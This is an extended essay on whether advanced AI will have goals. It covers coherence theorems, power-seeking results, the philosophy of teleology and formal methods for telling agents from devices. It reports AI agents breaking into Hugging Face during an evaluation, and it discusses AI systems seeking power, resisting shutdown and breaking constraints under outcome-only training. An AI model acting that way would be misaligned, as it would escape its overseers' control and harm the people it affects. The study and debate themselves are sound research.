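Shah's construction depends on treating an entire world-history as an outcome. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined this choice in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In one example, an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states of the world at a moment, the agent is as incoherent as the one with the fruit, because it has spent $150 to end up where it started. But it may just have preferred a history that includes the round trip, if outcomes are whole histories. Grace makes the same point with a passenger who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She wanted to visit Paris, so the airline hasn't exploited her, even though she ends up where she started with less money.

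If outcomes are defined as histories, no observable behaviour counts as incoherent. Shah acknowledges that the theorem is more informative when outcomes are states, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system will have preferences only about states, and such preferences leave out a lot that people care about. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book each year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment doesn't settle whether she succeeded, because the records from earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him another example, a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

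Ngo found that even a definition of coherence in terms of states rules out very little behaviour. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without being incoherent. So can an agent with strange enough beliefs, since an observer who sees only some of its actions can always find beliefs that would justify them. Agents also never return to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco, for example, is older and remembers the trip. We normally ignore such differences, but the theorem doesn't require an agent to. Ngo concluded that it would be better to drop formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour and use Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the overall argument.

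One commenter tried to repair the argument by treating histories as the same outcome unless the difference between them would matter to some process that shapes agents, such as a designer or natural selection. The difference between two random series of robot twitches matters to no such process, so both count as the same outcome, and no utility function can rank the series that occurred above the other. Coherence then does constrain behaviour. Ngo replied that the argument now relies on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments add little to those facts.

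Most utility functions may be more dangerous than the robot's, but that also depends on what counts as an outcome. Alex Turner, who works on a mathematical theory of power-seeking, defended a version of this claim in the comments under Shah's post. His theorems show that, for most randomly drawn reward functions, a sufficiently far-sighted agent does best to keep more final states within reach. For instance, suppose being switched off leads a robot to one final state and staying on lets it choose among three others. If we draw a value for each of the four states independently from the same distribution, the chance that the best one requires staying on is 3/4.

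Now suppose we assign the random values to sequences of actions. A robot that chooses between two actions at each of ten steps has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and half of them begin with each action. The best sequence is therefore equally likely to begin with either one, even if one of them switches the robot off, because commands the robot issues without power still count as actions. Turner granted that twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, and that a sceptic could object that people don't choose machines' reward functions at random.

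### Pressure on what is inside

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks people overestimate what Shah's argument proves. It proves that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others.

Her other objection is that finding a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She imagines two cars parked in driveways, with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying each other's company. The other couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second couple eventually to settle their disagreement and drive off.

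Grace's more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening access and can't attend the morning classes, when $5 would have bought ordinary access. The program might have wanted this sequence, or it might like agreeing to things. But if it wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these preferences differently in different comparisons, then it is wasting money it wants to save and has a reason to change.

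The pressure can also come from outside, since the program's makers may correct it or a more consistent competitor may replace it. Grace expects such corrections to leave an agent close to where it began. If it is indifferent between buying and not buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of purchases. It will then waste less, and so be more effective at bringing about whatever it already favoured. She thinks few agents will end up twitching this way unless somebody designs them to.

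AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose primary author is Grace, says that the pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter. It lists roughly what must be true before an agent will reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to matter to it. It must also respond to the prospect of loss by becoming more consistent. An agent with circular preferences could instead conclude that losing money is good, since each exchange that led to the loss was good.

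Humans are evidence that it can be weak. In the Allais paradox, which Grace mentions, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Someone who makes both choices is not maximising expected utility over these sums of money, because the first choice requires 0.11 × U($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × U($5m) + 0.01 × U(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

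Grace's argument applies to a creature that twitches because it has conflicting urges, but it gives no reason to expect a random number generator to change. Shah and Grace largely settled their disagreement in the comments by distinguishing weak goals from strong ones. A system has weak goals if it has some drive towards something at least sometimes, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence could push a system from weak goals to strong ones, though neither knew how hard. But he denied that intelligence alone brings even weak goals. He thought a superintelligent expert system could plausibly care about nothing, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

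The title of Shah's post may have caused part of the misunderstanding. Rob Bensinger pointed out in the same discussion that "imply" tends to mean "make probable" in ordinary English, whereas Shah meant logical implication. Bensinger suggested several alternatives, including "entail", which is now in the title.

### Health points

Ngo replied that Grace's argument relies on a concept that nobody has defined. If we define an agent's preferences by its behaviour, Shah's construction makes every agent coherent. Grace avoids this by talking about internal preferences, but in a footnote she suggests that these are tendencies to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo regards this as another definition by behaviour. He said he didn't think it was false that anything with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximiser, but that he didn't know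 what the claim meant and didn't think anyone else did either.

He compared utility to a video game character's health points. The character dies when the points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about such games, for example that having more points is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, so health points clearly have something to do with health, but we don't know what it would mean for a real person to have 43 of them.

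Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, thought the comparison favoured Grace. He argued that if someone proved that doctors could best decide whom to treat first by assigning each patient a number of health points, doctors would have learned something valuable, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed that health points could be useful for deciding whom to treat, and compared this to the way economists use utility. But he thought a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with the most health points possible would neglect cells, tissues and metabolism. He feared that people who use utility to reason about designing AI systems make the same mistake.

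Grace's parked cars work as an example because we already know what a couple is and how to find out what each partner wants. Ngo is right that we have no comparable way to list the preferences inside an AI system, but his objection doesn't show that there are none. An engineer who watches an assistant waste money every week has a reason to fix it even without a definition of a preference. But we need a definition to forecast how far such corrections will go in a system that nobody has built yet.

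Ngo later mentored an attempt to supply one. In *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, dx26 (2024) gave a preliminary definition that compares two ways of drawing a policy at random. The first draws directly from all possible policies. The second draws a reward function, favouring simple ones, and then draws a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's coherence is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. Shah's construction no longer makes every policy equally coherent, because a reward function that specifies a long series of random twitches is complicated and so is rarely drawn. The paper demonstrates a difference between the two methods in small artificial worlds, and notes that the measure depends on the details of the sampling.

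### What Yudkowsky claimed

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed Shah's post and agreed with its central argument, but thought it refuted a claim Eliezer Yudkowsky had never made. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote some of the work on coherence that Shah was answering. Kosoy read Yudkowsky's claim as applying only to agents that already have goals. On this reading, such agents must maximise expected utility to be coherent, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying them.

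Yudkowsky's summary fits Kosoy's reading. He wrote that if optimisation is strong enough to remove plainly wasteful behaviour, we should be unable to predict any particular violation of coherence. He didn't discuss there where goals come from. Behaviour is wasteful only if the agent, or somebody shaping it, wants something. Shah noted that in *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*, one of the talks he was responding to, Yudkowsky does say that the AI's programmers give it "objects of concern".

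Shah answered that it hardly matters whether Yudkowsky made the stronger claim, because readers came away believing it. That could be true even if Kosoy is right about Yudkowsky. Shah said he used to hear people argue quite often that a superintelligence would satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, would therefore have a utility function, and would therefore gather power and kill everyone.

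Kosoy agreed that calling an agent an expected utility maximiser is empty without further constraints, but concluded that the theorem's assumptions are unsuited to studying goal-directed behaviour and that researchers should look for better ones. Shah concluded more narrowly that anyone who predicts that a system will have goals needs evidence from outside the theorem. Shah has since come to think it more likely that powerful systems will be goal-directed.

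### Training on outcomes

The dispute resumed under Shah's post in 2026 with a comment apparently by Yudkowsky, since two other participants refer to it as Eliezer's. The comment starts from the circular trades in fruit and argues that in almost any training environment that grades later outcomes, a strategy that goes round in circles gets a worse grade. Natural selection has likewise left animals that mostly behave as if they ranked their desires. According to the comment, the reply that an agent might prefer histories containing circular trades misses the point of the original argument, because training would eliminate such preferences.

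The comment cites as evidence an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how they did it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* The comment says that agents with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do this. That is plausible, but agents could carry out a long attack and also have preferences about how they do things, as long as those preferences didn't rule out the attack.

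Another participant replied that the argument has two parts. The first has to show that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that if it does, and is competent enough, it will seek power and resources. Shah's point was that the second part can't stand alone, and training on outcomes is a good candidate for the first. This participant also very strongly expected, by default, that powerful future systems would care almost exclusively about outcomes. The disagreement was over whether this needs its own argument. The participant thought that it does, and that the lack of a conclusive proof gives people trying to make AI safe an opportunity.

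Someone else objected that "coherence arguments" is the best current name for a wide class of arguments, including the comment's argument about training, and that critics keep defining it too narrowly. The participant who wanted two parts answered that people had always used the term in the narrower sense, and that a prediction about what AI developers will do is a different kind of claim from a theorem about preferences. This disagreement is mostly about what the term covers. If it includes the prediction, coherence arguments can support the claim that AI systems will have goals, but only if the prediction is correct.

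The same participant illustrated how much depends on what agents care about by describing a class of teenagers who play a stock-market game to make the prices on the screen match their favourite funny numbers, such as 69 and 666. They don't care about ending up with the most pretend money, so the market is full of easy profits that nobody takes. Someone replied that these players would soon run out of money and leave the trading to players with more consistent methods, so markets create pressure towards coherence even if no one in them wants it. The reply assumes that some players want the money, or at least trade as if they did, because otherwise there would be no one to take over the trading.

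Grading by outcome also removes less than the comment suggests. Two training runs that end in the same result get the same reward, however they got there. An agent that pays three pennies to go round in a circle scores worse than one that stays put, if pennies count towards the grade. But an agent that insists on peeling its apples clockwise loses no reward, so training gives it no reason to stop. Training discourages only those preferences about the path that make the result worse.

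Some of these are preferences that people want AI systems to have. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) discusses agents that act for people in the real world, for example by making phone calls. Such an agent should keep to business hours, complete any authentication a call requires and not keep ringing someone who doesn't answer. *RLVP* argues that a reward based only on outcomes can't express these constraints, because breaking them often improves apparent success. This supports the view that training on results makes agents less scrupulous about how they get them. But *RLVP* proposes penalising the path as well as rewarding the outcome, and developers who adopt this method will be training their agents partly on histories.

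## Balls, thermostats and guided missiles

In the 1940s philosophers and engineers were already arguing about which systems have goals, and tried to settle the question without mentioning preferences or utility. They wanted a description of behaviour that fit both a hunting falcon and a torpedo chasing a ship but, unlike Shah's construction, did not fit everything.

### Purpose as feedback

The debate began with a short paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to an anti-aircraft predictor that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build. The device was meant to use an aircraft's track to predict where the aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

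Rosenblueth and colleagues call an object's behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admit this definition is vague and explain it mainly through contrasts. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final position. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in itself, because reaching a goal is part of how it works.

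The torpedo has negative feedback, which means its distance from the goal, or error, controls what it does next. A thermostat is a more familiar example. If someone sets it to 20°C and the room is at 17°C, the error is three degrees and the heater comes on. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and at 20°C the heater goes off. In a missile, the error is the angle between its course and the direction of the target. If the target turns, the angle grows and the missile turns too.

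Feedback can also make a machine miss. Suppose each correction turns a missile back by k times its error, so that

new error = (1 − k) × old error

With k = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees becomes 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With k = 2.5, it becomes −15, then 22.5, then −33.75, and the missile swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails in much the same way, and compare it with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

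Some purposeful behaviour is too fast to correct once it has started. When a frog strikes at a fly, the strike is over before new signals from the frog's eyes could alter it. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, because signals from the fly directed it at the start.

### Plasticity and persistence

Over the next two decades, Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel developed a more general account, which Nagel called the system-property theory. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) sets out the theory's two central ideas. A system is *plastic* if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances to stay on course. A falcon is both, because it heads for its prey from wherever it starts and changes direction when the prey does.

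Nagel wanted to define goals without using words such as "goal", "purpose" or "intention". His definition lists the variables that affect whether a system is in some state G. A *primary variation* is a change in one variable that would take the system out of G if the other variables stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if the other variables then change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. For a heated room, G might be a temperature near 20°C. Opening a window in January is a primary variation, and the thermostat compensates by running the heater for longer.

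If the definition counts only what a system has actually done, it has trouble with failure. A missile that follows a decoy was still aiming at its target. The natural remedy is to refer to what the system would do:

A system S is directed towards an outcome G if and only if

1. for every starting state in some range K, if S were to start there, it would reach G (plasticity)
2. for every disturbance in some range D, if it were to occur, S would change its behaviour so that it still reached G (persistence)

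A disturbance here is anything that would prevent G if S did not compensate. Nagel thought goal-directedness comes in degrees, so a system with wider ranges is more goal-directed.

### A ball, a pendulum, a dry stream and a cat

A ball in a bowl meets both clauses. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and it returns if someone flicks it. Hardly anyone would say it has a goal, so the condition seems too easy to meet.

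To exclude the ball, Nagel followed Sommerhoff in requiring that the variables controlling the outcome be independent of one another. His example is the governor of a steam engine, whose arms spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. In the bowl, the ball's position always determines the force that pushes it back. For a small displacement x in a round bowl of radius R, that force is about −mgx/R, where m is the ball's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Other philosophers required negative feedback instead, which also excludes the ball because it has no sensor. Tugby regards the two requirements as complementary.

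Both repairs require us to look inside the system, although much of the theory's appeal was that we could recognise a goal by watching. After a gust of wind, a pendulum returns to its lowest point in smaller and smaller swings, so it meets both clauses, but Nagel's requirement excludes it for the same reason as the ball. Suppose a second bob is in a place without gravity, where a sensor measures its angle and a motor pushes it with exactly the force that gravity would have supplied. The two bobs respond identically to every gust, but only the second passes the independence test, because someone could have wired the motor differently. The test identifies which bob an engineer could easily make settle somewhere else, but it doesn't help us predict what either will do in the wind.

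One could also accept that the ball is goal-directed to a very small degree. Its range K is narrow, since a ball outside the bowl won't roll back in. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted such cases, and in 1950 they gave a magnetic compass as an example of something goal-directed. But on this view the term covers a great many things that merely settle into equilibrium.

A goal that does not exist causes the opposite problem. Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. The plasticity clause fails because no route leads there. Requiring feedback adds a second difficulty, since a missing stream sends no signals. We could say that the salmon would have reached the stream if it were still flowing, but this approach is little help when the goal is impossible. If someone looks for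 the largest prime number, there is no sensible answer to what they would do if it existed.

Another fix is to require an internal representation of the goal. The philosopher Frederick Adams suggested that a thermostat's dial represents its target, and that the feedback comes from this representation. On this view, a thermostat set to 20°C has that temperature as its goal even if its heater is too weak to reach it. But we then have to explain what makes the position of a dial a representation, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds it difficult to see how simple systems could literally have representations.

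The cat example comes from the philosopher Israel Scheffler. The cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but nothing comes out. It would chase a mouse if one appeared, and it would go for a bowl of cream if someone put one down. Both clauses hold for the mouse and for the cream, so we can't use them to determine which one the cat is crouching there to get. We could settle this by appealing to what the cat intends, but intention is one of the notions Nagel wanted to do without.

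Rosenblueth and Wiener argued in 1950 against judging a machine's goal by its designers' intentions, because a weapon might persistently pursue victims its designers never meant it to kill. By that standard, we would have to say that the weapon was aiming at something else all along. A description of what the weapon does would be more useful to the people it is pursuing.

### Live wires and fragile dishes

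Tugby points out that philosophers have had the same difficulties defining dispositions, such as fragility or solubility. On the simplest definition, which is also a counterfactual, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. For example, a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it.

The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power to a live wire at the instant of contact, so that no current flows. Philosophers call such a device a fink. If the owner of Scheffler's cat offered it salmon just as the mouse appeared, the offer would act as a fink, because the cat would not catch the mouse even though it had been after it.

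To repair the account of dispositions, David Lewis added the condition that the thing keeps the internal property responsible for the disposition for long enough. This excludes finks, but other counterexamples remain. Boron rods can prevent a chain reaction in a pile of uranium without changing the uranium, which is still disposed to react. Similarly, strange shadows might keep making a bird of prey miss without changing what it is trying to do. The counterfactual can also be true when the disposition is absent. In one of Lewis's examples, a polystyrene dish isn't fragile, but if someone struck it, the noise would so annoy a bystander that he would tear it apart. Tugby compares this with the cat that would go for cream although it was not crouching there for cream.

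The qualification "unless something gets in the way" is hard to make precise, because nobody could list every possible obstacle. If we define an obstacle as whatever prevents the outcome, the condition becomes trivial, because any system would reach G unless something prevented it. We could refer to ideal conditions instead, but we would probably need to know the goal already to tell which conditions are ideal.

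Tugby does not claim to have proved that every such definition must fail, but he takes the difficulties as a reason to consider reversing the explanation, so that a system's goal makes the counterfactuals true. On the view he favours, to have a goal is to have a certain kind of *power*, an irreducible property directed towards an outcome whether or not the outcome happens. The salmon can then be heading for its stream even though it never arrives. Tugby acknowledges that it isn't clear whether this view covers impossible goals.

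Even if such powers exist, an engineer would have to discover them by testing a system or examining its parts. A proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman seems more useful for that purpose. They say that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the right way in a suitable proportion of cases. For a missile, the test would be how often it would hit its target across many circumstances, and one freak failure would hardly change the result. Someone still has to choose which cases to count and what proportion is enough.

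### Whether biology needs goals

Okasha questions an assumption behind this debate, that goal-directed systems form a natural kind with something important in common. Biologists have counted a tadpole's growth into a frog, a salamander's regrowth of a limb and a salmon's journey home as goal-directed. Each reliably reaches an end despite disturbances, but knowing how one works doesn't help us understand how the others do. People tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, so perhaps we group these processes together only because they all remind us of somebody trying to do something.

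Human behaviour also fits the system-property theory poorly. People often drop a goal after one failure, so they aren't always persistent, yet most theorists count deliberate human action as goal-directed. Okasha suspects that they include it because of the mental representation behind it. He thinks an inner representation of the end state is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes share. But this account would cover the tadpole only if its genes represented the adult frog, which is a controversial claim.

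The biologist Ernst Mayr had instead attributed goal-directedness in organisms to an evolved genetic program that encodes the endpoint of a process. He thought negative feedback makes such a process more precise but doesn't make it goal-directed. Okasha replies that the genome is not a fixed set of instructions, because gene activity often depends on surrounding conditions.

An animal's behaviour can mislead observers about the mechanism behind it. *Portia* spiders take detours round obstacles to reach prey they can no longer see. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they first seem to study the terrain as if planning a route. Under the system-property theory the spider may still be goal-directed, since it gets round the obstacle. Psychologists who study rats and levers use the term more strictly. Okasha notes that an insect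 flying towards a light would count as goal-directed for Mayr and Nagel, but is an example of mere instinct in the psychologists' debate. Dennett, who would take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, saw no sharp line between real and "as if" cases.

### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) returns to the ball and the bowl in discussing AI. Flint defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move from a broad set of configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The basin corresponds to K in the counterfactual condition, and the target set to G. Flint applies the definition to the whole system, including whatever acts and whatever it acts on.

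He accepts that a ball in a valley is a weak optimising system. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom makes the system stronger, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle of water with its cap on is not one either. The water stays inside, but it was inside to begin with, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

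Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving a guess downhill on a curve. The curve is f(x) = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2, and its slope is 4x(x² − 2). At each step the program subtracts 0.001 times the slope from its guess. Starting at 1, where the slope is −4, it moves to 1.004 and continues towards 1.41421… If someone changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, it still converges to the square root of 2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference.

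Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but some guesses don't lead his program to the right answer. From −1, it settles on −1.41421…, where the curve is also zero. From 0, it never moves, because the slope there is zero. From 100, it jumps to about −3,899 and then swings even further the other way, like the missile that overcorrects. These failures don't undermine Flint's definition, since he holds that every basin has an edge, but they do make the basin smaller than he claims.

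A growing tree also qualifies. It can end up in many shapes, and cutting off a branch changes which one it reaches, so Flint's target set contains every arrangement in which the tree is fully grown. This is a natural way to treat a system with several possible end states, but it helps less with Scheffler's cat, because we can't tell from a set that contains both catching a mouse and drinking cream which one the cat is waiting for. The dry stream is harder still, because the system of fish and river doesn't tend towards a state where the salmon is in its home stream. By Flint's definition, the system is therefore not optimising for that, whatever is going on inside the fish.

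Flint distinguishes optimising systems, which his definition covers, from goal-directed agents. He counts the tree as only the first, and a robot with the goal of moving a ball as both. One difference he describes is how easily someone could give the system a new target. A small change to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place. No comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different spot, and changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. By this measure a thermostat is closer to the robot than to the ball, since anyone can turn the dial. This test captures much of what Adams wanted from representation, and we can apply it without deciding whether a dial represents anything.

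Flint also compares systems by the disturbances they can absorb. A self-driving car may still reach its destination if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone alters critical code in its memory. The kinds of disturbance a system can absorb are a better guide to whether it will resist being switched off than the number of kinds. A thermostat compensates for an open window but does nothing to stop a person from unplugging it. Among Flint's examples, the tree recovers best from damage to itself, since it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base.

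## Goals as the best explanation of behaviour

Nagel and Flint both define a goal by what a system would do after a disturbance, regardless of the observer. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, starts with the observer, asking how someone playing chess against a computer can predict its next move. He describes three methods, which he calls stances.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

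In the *physical stance*, the player predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle the player could trace the effect of each keystroke through every circuit until the reply came out, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. The physical stance is useful mainly when something has gone wrong, for example to predict that a computer won't reply if it isn't plugged in.

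The *design stance* assumes that each part works as designed. Someone with the program's code can work out the computer's move by following the instructions by hand, without knowing what the chips are made of. The prediction fails if a chip malfunctions.

The *intentional stance* also assumes that the design is a good one. The player predicts the program's move by working out which move is most rational given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules of chess and the information it has. If he has a weakness for trading knights for bishops, he may expect the computer to offer that trade, but only if he thinks it has information about his weakness. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's best hope of beating one was to use the intentional stance.

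These predictions fail whenever the program has a flaw, and they seldom pick out a single move. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that the intentional stance can usually eliminate only about 90 per cent of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty. The stance often predicts outcomes better than moves. Shah has said that he couldn't predict how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would play against him, but could predict that Carlsen would win.

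Dennett calls anything whose behaviour someone can predict in this way an *intentional system*. The definition leaves open whether the system really has beliefs and desires, and whether something counts as an intentional system depends on the strategy of the person predicting it. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

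Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when the predictor doubts that the other stances are practical and has reason to think the system is well designed. Animals are well designed because of natural selection. We can predict that a mouse will avoid the hole where a cat is waiting and go to the one with cheese, even if we have never studied mice in mazes.

A chess computer's programmers designed it well, but only for playing chess. If a losing opponent reaches for the plug, someone using the intentional stance carefully would predict that the computer will go on computing until the power fails, because it has no information about the plug and no move that would affect it. Someone who reasoned only that the computer wants to win might wrongly expect it to try to stop the opponent. Dennett calls the computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because, unlike any person or animal,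 it is a machine for playing chess.

Whether the other stances are practical depends on who is predicting. Someone with a program's code and enough time may not need to refer to goals to predict what it will do, even if the program baffles everyone else.

### Two programs for one robot

Ronny Fernandez's December 2019 reply to Shah, mentioned earlier, rests on a similar idea. He asks whether the utility function that fits the twitching robot is a good way to predict the robot's behaviour. On his account, a system is goal-directed if modelling it as an expected utility maximiser is more efficient than modelling it mechanically.

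A more efficient explanation can be one that is quicker to use or one that is shorter. Even with a chess program's source code, it is usually quicker to predict its move by asking what we would play in its position than by working through the code on paper. To see how explanations differ in length, consider two programs that predict the twitching robot. The first prints "twitch" over and over. The second contains a model of the world and a utility function that fits the twitches, and searches for the behaviour with the highest value. Both make the same predictions, but the second program is longer.

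This suggests an answer to a question Shah left open: what should count as a goal. Fernandez doesn't have to ban any utility function. A contrived one has to contain a record of the whole behaviour, and the program also needs code to maximise it, so the program can't be shorter than the record alone.

Fernandez also thinks the account explains why goal-directed systems would seek power. If we know what a system is maximising better than we know its exact behaviour, we predict it by imagining what we would do with the same aim. That usually includes staying switched on and acquiring resources. He expects this to be the best way to model most systems more intelligent than ourselves, but leaves the argument to another post.

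A commenter doubted that the account would help with the most important cases. To find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it would behave and compare that with what various maximisers would do. By then we could answer directly whether it will deceive us. This seems right for a system that exists only as a proposal. But if a system is already running, we can fit both maximiser and non-maximiser models to its past behaviour and use the better one to predict what it will do next.

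### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a probability. It gives two descriptions of a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A *device* is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next output, based on the inputs and outputs so far. An *agent* has a utility function and, apart from occasional mistakes, chooses the outputs that best serve that function in its environment.

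Each description receives a weight before any evidence comes in. In the most general version, a description that takes ℓ bits to write has the weight 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it. This is the simplicity prior. The probability that each family gives to the observed behaviour is the weighted sum over its members:

M_device(behaviour) = sum over devices d of weight(d) × P(behaviour given d)

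M_agent(behaviour) = sum over utility functions u of weight(u) × P(behaviour given u)

The two families start with equal odds, so by Bayes' rule

P(agent given behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The accounts are easier to compare in bits. Each account's total is its own length plus the bits needed at each step to record what it failed to predict. An output to which the account gave probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits. A correct prediction made with certainty adds nothing, and a guess among four equally likely outputs adds 2 bits.

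Suppose an object can move in four directions, and the best mechanical account of its movements gives each direction equal probability at every step. That account takes almost no space to write, but recording the object's movements with it takes 2 bits per step. A goal account takes 20 bits to write, but it predicts the movements well enough that recording them takes only half a bit per step. After n steps, the totals are 2n bits for the mechanical account and 20 + 0.5n bits for the goal account, which are equal when n is about 13.3.

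| Steps | Mechanical account (bits) | Goal account (bits) | Probability of the goal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 0.03 |
| 13 | 26 | 26.5 | 0.41 |
| 14 | 28 | 27 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | 0.999 |

The goal account is therefore the better explanation from the fourteenth step onward. A utility function built to match the object's movements would never become the better explanation, because it would need 2 bits for every step it records, exactly as many as it saves.

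### Circles, balloons and random moves

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They limited the devices to rules that respond to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and its last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 possible situations and 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) deterministic rules. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

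In this experiment, a device account assigns a higher probability to a move the triangle has made before in the same situation. The first time the triangle meets a situation, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If it keeps making the same move there, the probability of that move rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. An agent account assigns a higher probability to a path when the triangle takes the shortest route. If the triangle makes the uniquely best move on each of T steps, the agent account, averaged over all possible error rates, gives the whole path a probability of 1/(T + 1). Twenty such moves therefore have a probability of 1/21, compared with less than one in a trillion if each move were chosen at random from the four.

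The results are in natural-logarithm units, so a difference of one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Lower costs are better.

| Path | Device cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The odds that the circling triangle is a device rather than an agent are more than a hundred million to one. The odds that the triangle going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent are about 940 to one. The triangle that takes a roundabout route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because reflexes of this kind would hardly ever get it there. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall counts as a device, although an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls.

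The method also attributes the random path to a device, with a probability of 92 per cent. But the simplest account, in which every move has a probability of 1/4, would have fitted the path better than either family, with a score of 138.6 (lower is better). The method favours the device because it has to divide all the probability between two families that both fit badly. It therefore classifies Shah's randomly driven robot correctly, but for a weak reason.

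In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The device explanation scored 64.49, where lower is better, and agents that must keep one goal throughout scored 92.14, so the triangle counts as a device in that comparison. Orseau and colleagues then included agents that occasionally switch goals. This lowered the agent score to 30.30 and made the triangle an agent by a very wide margin, although its path was the same. People often change their minds partway through something, which is an independent reason to include switching, but an observer can't tell from the grid alone whether to include it.

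On part of this path, the method showed that the triangle was no longer heading for the magenta balloon, but not which of the others it was heading for. Goals that would lead to the same moves explain those moves equally well. This matters for the Misspecified Goal argument because a system's behaviour could be overwhelming evidence that it has some goal without helping to distinguish the intended goal from a slightly wrong one.

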